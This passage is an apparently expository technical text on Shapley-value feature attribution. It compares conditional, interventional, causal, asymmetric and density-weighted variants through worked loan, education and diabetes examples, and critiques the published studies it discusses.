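The second method of Frye and colleagues does not estimate the distribution of the absent features at all. It trains a surrogate g to predict the model's output from the known features:

$$\min_g\ E_x\,E_S\left[\left(f(x)-g(x_S)\right)^2\right]$$

Here x is a training row and S is a random coalition. The conditional expectation $E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ is the function that minimises this error over the whole population. Once trained, the surrogate gives v(S) in one evaluation, whereas Yeh and colleagues estimate that sampling takes 10 to 100 runs of the model. They also point out that the surrogate is harder to train than the original model because it must handle every subset of the inputs.

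A network still needs a value in every field, so the analyst must choose how to fill the empty ones. Frye and colleagues use a value that never occurs in the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) uses zero and adds a column for each feature to mark whether that feature is absent, so that the network can distinguish a debt of zero from an unknown debt.

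The same study also uses random forests, boosted trees and generalised additive models as surrogates. A generalised additive model predicts the output as a sum of separate terms, one for each feature and one for each marker, so learning a person's income must change its prediction by the same amount whether or not the debt is known. For the refused applicant, the exact change is 14 points when her debt is unknown and 8 when it is known, so an additive surrogate would be wrong even though the model itself is only income minus debt.

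### When every value is unique

The most direct estimate of a conditional expectation averages the outputs of the rows that match exactly:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[x^i_S=x_S]\,f(x^i)}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[x^i_S=x_S]}$$

This works for the ten loan applicants because each income and each debt occurs five times. Suppose the bank had recorded the amounts to the penny, so that no two applicants shared an income or a debt. The refused applicant would be the only person with her income, so $\hat v$ for income alone would be her score, 35. The same would be true for debt alone. Each feature would then receive 5 points, instead of the 11 and −1 that the original data gave.

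The same thing happens with any model and any number of features d. If every value in the data is unique, one known feature identifies the applicant, so $\hat v$ jumps from the average prediction to f(x) when the first feature is added. Each feature comes first in 1/d of the orderings, so each receives 1/d of the difference, even if the model ignores all but one of them. For an applicant who is not in the data, no row matches and the estimate is undefined.

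A surrogate can make a prediction for any income, but it can still have this problem. Yeh and colleagues prove that the surrogate with the lowest possible training error is exactly this estimate, because for any set of known values, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average output of the training rows that share them. If only one row does, the best prediction is that row's output. A flexible enough network can therefore learn to return the applicant's output, 35, from her income alone.

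Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights or an early stop to training, works against this by making the surrogate give similar outputs for similar inputs. In effect, it pools people with similar incomes. Too much pooling causes a different error, which depends on the estimator. The table gives the refused applicant's attributions of income and debt, in that order, when the estimates of v({income}) and v({debt}) use more or fewer rows:

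| Rows used for each estimate | Nearest-neighbour method: absent values from these rows | Surrogate: average output of these rows |
|---|---|---|
| only her own | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| the five with about the same value | 11, −1 | 11, −1 |
| all ten | 20, −10 | 5, 5 |

When the nearest-neighbour method uses all ten rows, it gives the interventional attributions. An oversmoothed surrogate predicts 25 until both features are known, so the last feature added receives the whole difference. Nearly equal attributions for all features can therefore mean that a surrogate has either memorised its training data or learned almost nothing.

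Yeh and colleagues argue that surrogates can't capture the real conditional value, because they are trained on the model's outputs only at the data points. Any regression on a sample has the same restriction, and regression can still work well. Their theorem covers the training optimum, so it has little bearing on a regularised network applied to new people. The true value depends on the model's outputs between the data points. Yeh and colleagues also write that it should depend on the model's behaviour off the data manifold, but inputs that cannot occur have no weight in a conditional expectation. An analyst with extra applicant records can reduce the problem by adding them to the surrogate's training set. The records don't need known outcomes, because the model supplies the outputs.

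### Measuring estimation error

In simulations using linear and nonlinear models with various degrees of feature dependence, Aas and colleagues found that their estimators came closer to the exact conditional attributions than Kernel SHAP with independent draws did. They also report that path-dependent TreeSHAP can be highly inaccurate. These results show that the new estimators approximate their target better, but, as in the simulations by Janzing and colleagues, which value function performs better depends on the chosen target.

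A simplified distribution can also make the attributions worse. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) explains models that predict a patient's survival from repeated measurements. Its conditional sampler assumes that each measurement depends linearly on those from the previous period, with normal noise. On synthetic data, the sampler halved the root-mean-square error for one model, from 0.0064 with interventional sampling to 0.0032. For another model, it doubled the error from 0.0135 to 0.0273, about the same as for attributions made of random noise. Anokhina and colleagues suspect that the second model had not learned the linear correlations in the data. If so, part of the error may come from the model rather than the sampler.

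On real data nobody knows the exact values, but one can still compare estimators. Because the conditional expectation minimises squared error, the average error of an estimate on new rows splits into two parts:

$$E\left[(f(X)-\hat v(S))^2\right]=E\left[(f(X)-v(S))^2\right]+E\left[(v(S)-\hat v(S))^2\right]$$

The first part is the same for every estimator, so the estimator with the lowest total has the most accurate coalition values on average. For the loan decision, the normal distribution's estimate of 0.45 for people who earn 60 gives an average squared error of 0.2225, and the correct value of 0.2 gives 0.16. The check must use rows that were not used to fit the estimator, since a surrogate that has memorised its training data has no error on them. The check also averages over people, so an estimator that does well overall can still be wrong about one unusual applicant. The shapr package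 for R and Python makes such comparisons practical because it offers a broad range of conditional estimators.

Rerunning the explanation with different random seeds instead tests how much it varies between runs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for two neural networks that predict diabetes from eight features. They explained 79 test cases five times each and compared every pair of runs. The conditional estimator used inference trees fitted to 313 training rows, with 1,000 random draws. The interventional estimator was Kernel SHAP with a new random background of 100 rows in each run.

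| Model | Attribution | Pairs with the same three top features | Pairs with different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformer | conditional | 85.7% | 5.2% |
| transformer | interventional | 73.8% | 7.1% |
| simple network | conditional | 82.2% | 5.8% |
| simple network | interventional | 80.1% | 9.0% |

Averaged over the two models, the top three features were the same in 83.9 per cent of pairs for conditional SHAP and 77.0 per cent for interventional SHAP. Hwang and colleagues caution that this does not isolate the effect of conditioning. When they gave the interventional method all 313 rows as background, its measured disagreement on this data set fell to about zero, so the unequal amounts of data could explain the gap. The test also kept the training data fixed, so it does not measure how much the trees would change with other patients. Nor does stability imply accuracy, since a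 surrogate that had memorised its training data would give the same wrong attributions in every run.

### Copies and proxies when the values are exact

Some surprising conditional attributions are not estimation errors, so better software will not remove them. Suppose a model's score depends on income and years at the current address, which are independent. One applicant's income raises her score 12 points above the average, and her years at the address raise it another 5. Interventional and conditional SHAP both attribute 12 points to her income and 5 to her years at the address.

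Now suppose the data also include her monthly income and her income in another currency, but the model uses neither. Any one of the three income columns determines the other two, so in the conditional game the first one added contributes all 12 points and the other two contribute nothing. Each comes first among the three in a third of the orderings, so each gets 4 points. Interventional SHAP still gives all 12 points to the column the model uses.

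| Income columns in the explanation | Conditional attribution of each | Years at address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

With three columns, years at the address ranks first. The way the bank stores its data would lead someone who reads only the ranking to underestimate how much income matters. Adding the attributions of the three columns recovers the 12 points. One can also treat the columns as a single player, an approach that *groupShapley* (2021) develops for groups of features.

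Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove the general rule that if m features each determine the others and the model uses only one, each receives 1/m of the credit. The exact-match estimate gives the same equal shares when no two applicants share a value, because it then treats every column as a copy of every other. Unique values in a small sample do not justify this split, as real copies would.

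Mohseni and colleagues have malware detectors in mind, which examine a program file without running it. Compressing or encrypting a malicious program changes many measurements of the file together, so several features may carry nearly the same information. For a feature R that a model ignores and a feature B that determines its output g(B), their second result gives

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\left(E[g(B)\mid R=r]-E[g(B)]\right)$$

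The earlier formula for an unused, normally distributed feature is a special case.

The sign of that credit depends on the data. Suppose a model's score equals income, the average income is 40, and the explanation includes home ownership, which the model does not use. Owning a home receives +5 in a city where homeowners earn 50 on average, and −5 in a retirement town where they earn 30. The model is the same in both places, and the applicant could be too, so the sign does not show the direction in which home ownership moves the score.

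Their experiment is less convincing than the proofs. They added exact duplicates of features to a malware data set and measured how much attribution the original features lost. With LightGBM, a tree-based model, and one duplicate of each feature, the originals lost 49.5 per cent, close to the predicted half. But as the number of duplicates rose to 100, the loss levelled off at 40 to 50 per cent, although the rule predicts that it should keep growing. With XGBoost, another tree-based model, the losses were erratic, and some original features gained attribution. Mohseni and colleagues explain both patterns by how the trees choose among identical columns. That means the trees used different columns, which would change interventional attributions too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of conditioning from a change in the model.

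### Why shared credit can be correct

For someone who wants to know what the features reveal about the outcome, giving credit to a copy is no mistake. If the bank lost the annual income column, monthly income would serve just as well. Frye and colleagues make this argument precise. Suppose a model's output equals the true probability of an outcome y given all the features. Then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\int p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}=p(y\mid x_S)$$

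so each coalition's value is the best prediction that its features allow. The attributions then describe how the data predict the outcome, and the model's formula no longer matters.

They tested this on drug-use survey data, using a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. With only ten yes-or-no features, they could take the conditional distributions directly from the data. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over people. A forest trained without a feature cannot use it, so this agreement is good evidence that conditional SHAP measures predictive information, at least for a model that fits well.

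In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues generated data for which the correct explanation was known. The 20 features normally agreed, apart from some noise, but 1 per cent of the rows were outliers in which the first five features were shifted away from the rest. A detector found every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions. Interventional SHAP failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP failed far less often. When interventional SHAP explains an outlier, its hybrid inputs break the same correlations, which creates more outliers. The experiment favours conditional SHAP for explaining broken correlations, but it used the exact distributions, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.

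This defence justifies crediting all three income columns, but not ranking each of them below years at the address, because each income column alone predicts 12 points of the score and years at the address predicts 5. The lower rank comes from the Shapley formula, which divides shared information among the columns that carry it. Someone choosing a single feature to measure should use v({i}) − v(∅), the change from learning that feature alone. This change is 12 points for each income column, however many copies the data contain.

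### Confidence intervals for importance across a population

Estimation error also matters when an analyst claims that a feature is important in general. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, from September 2026, gives confidence intervals for such claims, which shapr does not provide with proven coverage. The quantity is not the average of individual attributions. It is the Shapley value of a different game,

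$$V(S)=-E\left[\left(f(X)-v(S)\right)^2\right]$$

in which a feature earns credit by making the model's output easier to predict. The result is one non-negative number per feature for the whole population.

The simplest estimate is biased because random error in v(S) makes the squared difference too large on average. The method removes this bias by splitting the random draws into two halves, estimating v(S) from each, and multiplying the two differences instead of squaring one. It also uses one part of the data to estimate the dependence between features and another to estimate the importance.

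In one simulation the model is $2x_1+x_3$, and an unused feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Learning $x_2$ first explains 64 per cent of the variance of $2x_1$, or 2.56, and learning it after $x_1$ explains nothing more. The importance of $x_2$ is the average of these two amounts, 1.28. The method found $x_2$ significant in all 60 repetitions, which is correct under this definition of importance. However, the paper describes its target as a statement of "model-internal feature use", which this example contradicts because the model does not use $x_2$.

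The intervals work worst where features are strongly correlated. With 500 rows and independent features, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 91 to 96 per cent of repetitions. With two correlated features, the figures were:

| Correlation | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

More data did not solve the problem at high correlation. When the method assumed the wrong copula, coverage for the affected pair fell to 80 and 88 per cent. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends grouping the features or using a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled data. Given the 78 per cent at a correlation of 0.6, care seems warranted well below 0.9.

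None of these intervals applies to the refused applicant's own attributions. For one person, an analyst can refit the conditional estimator on resampled training rows, recompute the attributions each time and report how much they vary. That spread includes the uncertainty from limited data, but it will not reveal a wrong assumption shared by every refit.

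## Reading an attribution as a causal effect

Even an exact attribution does not show what would happen if the refused applicant earned more. The word "interventional" can mislead here because it refers to changing the income on the bank's form, not to the applicant taking a better-paid job. The two changes can have different effects on her score, and only the job can affect whether she repays a loan.

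### Changing what enters the model

Janzing and colleagues start from an ordinary causal problem. A hidden factor influences $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and all three influence an outcome Y. When $X_1$ happens to be high, the hidden factor probably is too, so the average of Y in such cases also reflects unusual values of $X_2$ and $X_3$. Setting $X_1$ from outside breaks its link with the hidden factor:

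$$E[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\int E[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\,p(x_2,x_3)\,dx_2\,dx_3$$

$X_2$ and $X_3$ stay correlated with each other but no longer depend on $X_1$.

The interventional value function follows from applying the same reasoning to the model's inputs. Each input normally copies one of the person's true features. Setting some inputs stops the copying only for those inputs, so the others keep their usual joint distribution, regardless of how the true features influence one another.

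Y is then the model's output, not a fact about the world, and the direction of causation can even be reversed. A disease causes its symptoms, but in a diagnostic program the recorded symptoms cause the prediction of disease.

The idea predates SHAP, which was published in 2017. Janzing and colleagues write that *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) already contained all of it, at least implicitly.

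Heskes and colleagues use the same do-operator but decline to separate features from inputs. Their interventions act on the person, so the absent features may respond:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\int f(x_S,u)\,p(u\mid do(X_S=x_S))\,du$$

Shapley values computed from this function are causal Shapley values. The disagreement with Janzing and colleagues is about what the intervention changes, and neither side has made a mathematical mistake.

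### Education, income and a loan

Suppose a model's score is simply income in thousands. The bank also records whether applicants have a degree, and the explanation includes education although the model ignores it. The applicants are distributed as follows:

| | Earns 20 | Earns 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | 40% | 10% |
| Degree | 10% | 40% |

The average score is 40. Graduates average 52 and everyone else averages 28. For an applicant with a degree and an income of 60, SHAP divides 20 points between education and income.

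Typing "degree" into the form changes no score, so the interventional value of knowing education alone is 40, and education's attribution is zero. The conditional value is 52, the average score of graduates. Once income is known, education adds nothing, so its conditional attribution is

$$\tfrac12\left[(52-40)+(60-60)\right]=6$$

and income gets 14.

The causal attribution depends on why graduates earn more. If education causes the whole gap, giving a degree to a randomly chosen person raises their expected income to 52, and education again gets an attribution of 6. But part of the gap may come from family wealth, which can help people both get a degree and find a well-paid job. If education adds 12 to everyone's expected income and wealth accounts for the other half of the gap, the same intervention raises expected income only to 46.

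| Attribution | Value of education alone | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Conditional | 52 | 6 | 14 |
| Causal, if education explains the whole gap | 52 | 6 | 14 |
| Causal, if it explains half the gap | 46 | 3 | 17 |
| Causal, if it explains none of the gap | 40 | 0 | 20 |

All five rows describe the same model, data and applicant. Neither an interventional attribution of zero nor a conditional attribution of 6 measures how getting a degree would change someone's score in real life.

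Even the causal attributions don't measure the size of the effect. If education explains the whole gap, a degree raises a person's expected score by 24 compared with having none, and by 12 compared with the average. Education's attribution is only 6 because half the orderings set income first, and a degree can't change the score once income is set. No row shows what this applicant would have earned without her degree.

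A change that raises the model's prediction may not raise actual repayment. Suppose 90 per cent of borrowers who earn 60 repay, compared with 80 per cent of those who earn 20, and the bank's model predicts exactly these rates. The average is 85 per cent. If education explains the whole income gap, a degree raises the average prediction to 88 per cent. Actual repayment also rises to 88 per cent if a higher income itself makes people more likely to repay. But suppose income has no effect on repayment, and steady work, which the bank does not record, raises both. A degree still raises the prediction to 88 per cent, but actual repayment stays at 85. The relation between income and repayment is the same in both cases, so the bank would train the same model.

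### Putting causes first

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep the conditional value function but average only over orderings in which known causes come before their effects. When education always comes before income, education gets 52 − 40 = 12 points of the applicant's score and income gets 8. They also allow the reverse order, with effects before causes, which favours immediate causes and here gives education 0 points and income 20.

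Frye and colleagues drop symmetry from their method because it forces an equal split between two features that carry the same information, even when one is known to cause the other. The game's other three properties still hold, but a feature that the model ignores can still receive credit, as with any method built on conditional values. The analyst can supply any part of the causal order, and with no causal knowledge the method reduces to ordinary conditional SHAP.

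One test of asymmetric SHAP used census data and a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The ordering placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small average attribution under ordinary conditional SHAP but the largest of all under the asymmetric version. It accounted for roughly 3 percentage points of the model's 85 per cent accuracy, which is substantial because the model is only 9 points more accurate than always predicting the more common class. Sex receives this credit because it helps predict features such as occupation, hours worked and marital status.

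The causal reading is fairly plausible here, since a person's job doesn't determine their sex. It is less reliable for education. If family wealth explains the whole income gap, a degree has no effect on income, but an analyst who puts education first because it comes earlier in life would still give it 12 points. Heskes and colleagues object more generally that conditional values can't distinguish a cause from a correlation due to a common cause.

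Shapley values that follow a declared causal order can depend on causal links of zero strength. Take a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins lands heads. Knowing one coin leaves the expected output at 1/2, and knowing both determines the output. When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each coin 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first coin precedes the second in the causal order, the attributions become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the second.

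*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) uses these one-directional attributions to argue against conditional SHAP. In the loan example, they are (12, 8) with education first and (0, 20) with income first, and their average is the conditional attribution, (6, 14). Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP treats each correlated feature as a cause of the other, and so confuses correlation with causation. He recommends interventional SHAP instead, and considers its extrapolation errors a practical problem with at least a partial remedy.

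The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than he claims. With two features, every Shapley value is an average over two orderings, whatever the value function. A conditional value of 52 is a correct prediction for someone known only to have a degree, and the reader makes a causal mistake only by taking it as the effect of getting a degree. The argument still shows why nobody should read conditional attributions causally by default.

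### Direct and indirect effects on the prediction

Causal Shapley values can separate a feature's direct effect, through its own input to the model, from its indirect effect, through changes in other features. At each step of an ordering, the direct effect is the change in the average output when the feature is set to its value and the distribution of the absent features is held fixed. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution changes in response to the feature being set. In the loan example, education's 6 points are entirely indirect and income's 14 are entirely direct.

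The split is more informative if the model also uses education. Suppose the score is income plus 10 points for a degree, and education still explains the whole income gap. The applicant's score is now 70, the average is 45, and the 25 points divide as follows:

| Attribution | Education, direct | Education, indirect | Income, direct | Income, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
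| Conditional | 3.5 | 6 | 14 | 1.5 |
| Causal | 5 | 6 | 14 | 0 |

Conditional and causal attributions now differ, even though nothing confounds education and income. Four fifths of people who earn 60 have degrees, so learning that someone earns 60 also raises their expected bonus for a degree. Conditional SHAP counts this increase as an indirect effect of income, but raising someone's income doesn't change whether they have a degree.

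Heskes and colleagues illustrate causal Shapley values with a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compare 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first and 6,241 for the second. Interventional SHAP attributes both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric attributions mostly credit the season, while causal Shapley values credit both temperature and season. Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation more natural because 13 degrees is warm for December and cool for October. Their argument is about what people find natural, and they say that user studies still need to test it.

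The analyst can use the method without a complete causal graph by sorting the features into ordered groups and stating, for each group, whether its members are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence one another. For the bicycle data, the order was time trend, then season, then weather. Setting one feature doesn't change the others in its group if they share a common cause, but if they influence one another, it changes them as much as observing the same value would.

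This can be too coarse. For education and income, putting education first attributes the whole gap to education and gives 6 points, while putting both in a common-cause group gives 0. If education explains half the gap, the correct answer is 3, and neither option produces it unless the bank also records family wealth. The software must also estimate conditional distributions, and Heskes and colleagues did this by assuming that the features were jointly normal.

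They write that causal Shapley values keep all the desirable properties of Shapley values. This is true of the game, including symmetry. But with respect to the model, they can fail both the dummy requirement and the support requirement. Suppose that education fully determines income, so every graduate earns 60 and everyone else earns 20, and compare two models for a graduate:

| Model | Education | Income |
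|---|---|---|
| income | 10 | 10 |
| 20, plus 40 for a degree | 20 | 0 |

The models make the same predictions for everyone who can exist, but their attributions differ. Education gets 10 points in the first model, which doesn't use it. In the second row, the calculation includes people without degrees who earn 60, because setting someone's income to 60 doesn't give them a degree. Causal knowledge therefore doesn't resolve the conflict between the two requirements, and an analyst who uses causal Shapley values may still have to extrapolate.

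### Contributions to the real outcome

All the methods so far explain predictions. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, want to explain outcomes that nobody can compute by running a program, such as whether customers stay with a video-streaming company. Their do-Shapley values use

$$v_{\text{do}}(S)=E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

where Y is now the real outcome. If Y is instead the output of a model, these are causal Shapley values. They further reduce to interventional attributions if no feature affects another, which is why the first and last rows of the education table agree.

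For the graduate who earns 60, suppose again that education explains the whole income gap. If income itself makes people repay, education contributes 1.5 percentage points to her expected repayment and income contributes 3.5. If steady work makes people repay instead and income has no effect, both contributions are zero, even though the bank's prediction depends only on income.

Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only attributions with the following four properties. The contributions sum to the effect of setting every feature, a feature with no effect in any context gets zero, and two features with the same effects get the same amount. The fourth property replaces linearity and requires the contributions to be the best fit, by weighted least squares, to the effects of setting each subset of features. The method does not guarantee efficiency with respect to the prediction,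 because the contributions sum to a change in the expected outcome, which need not equal f(x) minus the average prediction.

It needs much more causal knowledge. The analyst must supply a causal graph that also shows which variables share unrecorded causes, and must be able to calculate the effect of every subset of features from observational data. Checking whether this is possible for each subset separately takes exponential time, so Jung and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition: no variable may be linked to one of its direct effects through a chain of hidden common causes. The condition fails if, for example, income may affect repayment and unrecorded steady work affects both. Their results also assume discrete features and a bounded outcome.

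*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) fits one model of the whole causal system to the data and uses it to estimate every intervention, which saves deriving a separate formula for each subset. But if two causal systems fit the data equally well and imply different effects of income, fitting one of them doesn't show which is right.

### Associations created by a common effect

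In many prediction problems the outcome causes the features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+\text{noise}$$

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15 per cent of patients and is independent of breakfast.

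For a reading of 130, however, the formula implies a 97 per cent chance of diabetes if C is 30 and a 0.2 per cent chance if C is 90, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. Glucose is a collider, a common effect of breakfast and diabetes, and conditioning on a collider makes its causes dependent. Shapley values based on E[Y | known features] therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, as if it protected against diabetes.

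Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values intervene on the features that form the context and only observe the feature of interest:

$$\phi^{cc}_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left(E[Y\mid X_j=x_j,do(X_S=x_S)]-E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]\right)$$

Breakfast gets zero credit because a glucose level set by intervention contains no information about diabetes. Glucose still gets credit, partly because accounting for breakfast makes the glucose reading more informative. In general, a feature gets zero if the causal graph implies that it is independent of the outcome. The formula satisfies neither efficiency nor symmetry, because it treats the feature of interest differently from its context.

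In this example, do-Shapley values are zero for both features because neither causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values for a fitted model give a large breakfast a negative attribution, which Martin and Haufe call false. The attribution is false as a claim about diabetes, but it correctly describes the model, whose prediction falls when the recorded carbohydrate rises and the glucose reading stays fixed. A developer would want to know that, even though a patient might draw a dangerous conclusion from it.

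The first experiment used 3,000 random linear causal systems with eight features each. For each system, it compared one feature's coefficient on its own with its coefficient after observing a second feature, and after intervening on that second feature. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its original value, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, which was possible because the systems were linear and the noise was not normally distributed.

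A second simulation included body mass index, which raised the risk of diabetes and also affected two blood-sugar measurements. Conventional Shapley values made a high index look protective, and cc-Shapley values reversed the sign. Martin and Haufe wrote the causal system themselves, so they knew which sign was right.

The real-data example in the cc-Shapley paper has no such standard. It predicts the level of one protein from others in a known signalling network, and the cc-Shapley values were closer than conventional Shapley values to what each protein predicted on its own. But the paper argues elsewhere that one-feature measures are insufficient because features can matter only in combination. The two-coin model shows this, since each coin alone predicts nothing. The paper's own illustration, the product of two fair coin flips, doesn't show it, because a tail on either coin already rules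 out an outcome of 1. Agreement with one-feature measures is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is correct.

To use the method, an analyst needs the full causal graph and must assume it omits no common causes. The analyst must also fit two models for each feature in every context, so the exact calculation is practical only for a few features.

### When changing an input reveals a real cause

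Few analysts have a full causal graph. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask what analysts can learn about causes just by changing a model's inputs. For a yes-or-no feature, they switch the input from 0 to 1 for each person, hold the other inputs fixed, and average the change in the prediction.

They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that:

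- the data contain every relevant variable;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome, direct or indirect;
- the model gives the exact probability of the outcome for every input;
- the independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies.

The second condition rules out the blood test, but an analyst can often check that condition without knowing how the features affect one another. The claim that an average of zero rules out a direct cause seems too strong, because a feature can raise the outcome for some people and lower it for others, and these effects can cancel. The fourth condition excludes some of these cancellations but not all.

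Under the same conditions, a nonzero interventional attribution also indicates a direct cause, because a feature that the model's function ignores gets zero. It does not reveal indirect causes, so a degree that helps people repay only by raising their income would get zero.

Missing variables weaken the result. If the data lack a direct cause but include one of its causes or effects, that substitute can have a nonzero average. Some features that are neither causes nor substitutes can have one too. Independence tests detect two kinds of these false positives, but not a third. If a missing direct cause has no recorded substitute, Cheng and colleagues advise against any causal interpretation.

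In simulations with all variables recorded, the features that logistic regressions and random forests appeared to use matched the direct causes at rates above 90 per cent. When six direct causes were missing and had no substitutes, the rates fell to between 69 and 74 per cent. These figures may not count false positives. The printed formula divides the size of the union of the features used and the true causes by the number of true causes, which can never give less than 100 per cent. If Cheng and colleagues meant the intersection, they measured how many causes the method found, not how many features it wrongly flagged.

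Their insurance example shows how hard the third condition is to meet. The data come from a simulated network in which the cost of a claim has three direct causes: damage to the car, the car's value, and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest both reached 98.6 per cent accuracy. For the regression, the six largest average effects all belonged to categories of damage and theft. For the forest, two categories of accident severity ranked fourth and fifth, although accidents affect the cost only through other variables. An analyst who read the forest's input effects as causes would have been wrong about accidents, despite the forest's high accuracy.

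## Testing the proposed compromises

Two methods are meant to produce attributions that respect both the model and the data. Joint Baseline Shapley weights each hybrid input by how common it is, and ManifoldShap discards hybrids that look unrealistic. The conflict proof shows that each method must violate at least one of the dummy requirement, the support requirement and efficiency.

### Weighting hybrids by density

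Yeh and colleagues start from baseline attribution, which gives every absent feature its value in one fixed input b. Joint Baseline Shapley multiplies the model's output at each hybrid by the data density p there:

$$v_J(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,b_{\bar S})$$

If a hybrid never occurs, its density is zero and the model's output there has no effect. A second version averages over many baselines.

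The formula follows from a list of axioms. The value of S may depend on f and p only at inputs where the known features have their actual values. The value of the empty coalition may depend on f and p only at the baseline. A feature that affects neither f nor p must not change any value. Together, these three axioms allow v to depend only on f and p at the hybrid. Linearity in f and in p then makes v proportional to their product, and an efficiency axiom sets the constant to 1. The list also includes symmetry and robustness, which the uniqueness proof does not need.

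The conclusion is largely built into the axioms. The efficiency axiom requires the attributions to sum to f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b) instead of f(x) − f(b). The dummy axiom doesn't guarantee zero attribution for a feature that the model ignores if the density depends on that feature, as it does when the feature is correlated with others. Linearity in p means that doubling the density doubles every value, but a density has to integrate to 1. If the linearity axiom covers only mixtures of densities, the ordinary baseline value $f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$ satisfies it too, and only the efficiency and robustness axioms rule that value out.

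In the binary example, where $X_1=X_2$ and the model returns $x_1$, suppose the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The one-feature coalitions produce (1, 0) and (0, 1), which cannot occur, so their values are zero. The full coalition has value 1 × 1/2, and each feature receives 1/4. The method meets the support requirement but violates the dummy requirement, since $x_2$ gets credit even though the model ignores it. It also violates ordinary efficiency, because the attributions sum to 1/2 while f(x) − f(b) = 1.

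The refused loan applicant shows what this does to an explanation. Compare her with the most common kind of low earner, who earns 20 and owes 5:

| Known features | Hybrid (income, debt) | Score | Share of applicants | Score × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (20, 5) | 15 | 0.4 | 6 |
| income | (60, 5) | 55 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| debt | (20, 25) | −5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| both | (60, 25) | 35 | 0.4 | 14 |

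Ordinary baseline attribution gives income 40 and debt −20, which add up to the 20-point difference in scores. Joint Baseline Shapley gives income 7 and debt 1. Debt now appears to help her because a debt of 25 makes a high earner more typical, which raises debt's attribution under this method.

Taufiq and colleagues make the general objection that the method explains f × p and not f. Their example has two independent standard normal features and the model $f=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2-x_2^2/2)$, so

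$$f(x)\,p(x)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\left(-\frac{x_2^2}{2}\right)$$

The version with random baselines therefore gives feature 1 an attribution of zero at every input, although the model depends only on feature 1. The example is flawed because the average of this f is infinite, so interventional SHAP has no value for comparison. Cutting both features off at −3 and 3 makes the average finite and preserves the cancellation, so the objection still holds.

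Multiplying by a density also makes the result depend on how a continuous feature is recorded. If the bank stores the logarithm of income instead of income itself, the density at each hybrid is multiplied by that hybrid's income. The weight of a hybrid with an income of 60 then triples relative to one with an income of 20, even though every prediction stays the same.

### What the robustness result means

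In return, Joint Baseline Shapley offers protection against changes to the model in places with little data. Yeh and colleagues call a value function strongly T-robust if, for any two models and any density,

$$\max_x |f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\varepsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad |v_1(S)-v_2(S)|\le T\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } S$$

The robustness condition compares two models whose outputs, after multiplying by the data density, differ by at most ε at every point. The models may therefore differ a lot where data are rare but only a little where data are common. A method satisfies the condition if its value function changes by at most Tε between the two models, for some finite constant T. Joint Baseline Shapley satisfies it with T = 1, because its value function is the model's output times the density. Baseline attribution and conditional SHAP fail for every finite T.

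Conditional SHAP ignores impossible inputs, but it still fails strong T-robustness because the definition also covers rare inputs, including the one being explained. Suppose an applicant lies where the density is 0.0001, and a new model raises her score by 100. The density times the score change is only 0.01, but v(N) = f(x) rises by 100. No method that explains f(x) can avoid this, so strong T-robustness for every input is incompatible with ordinary efficiency.

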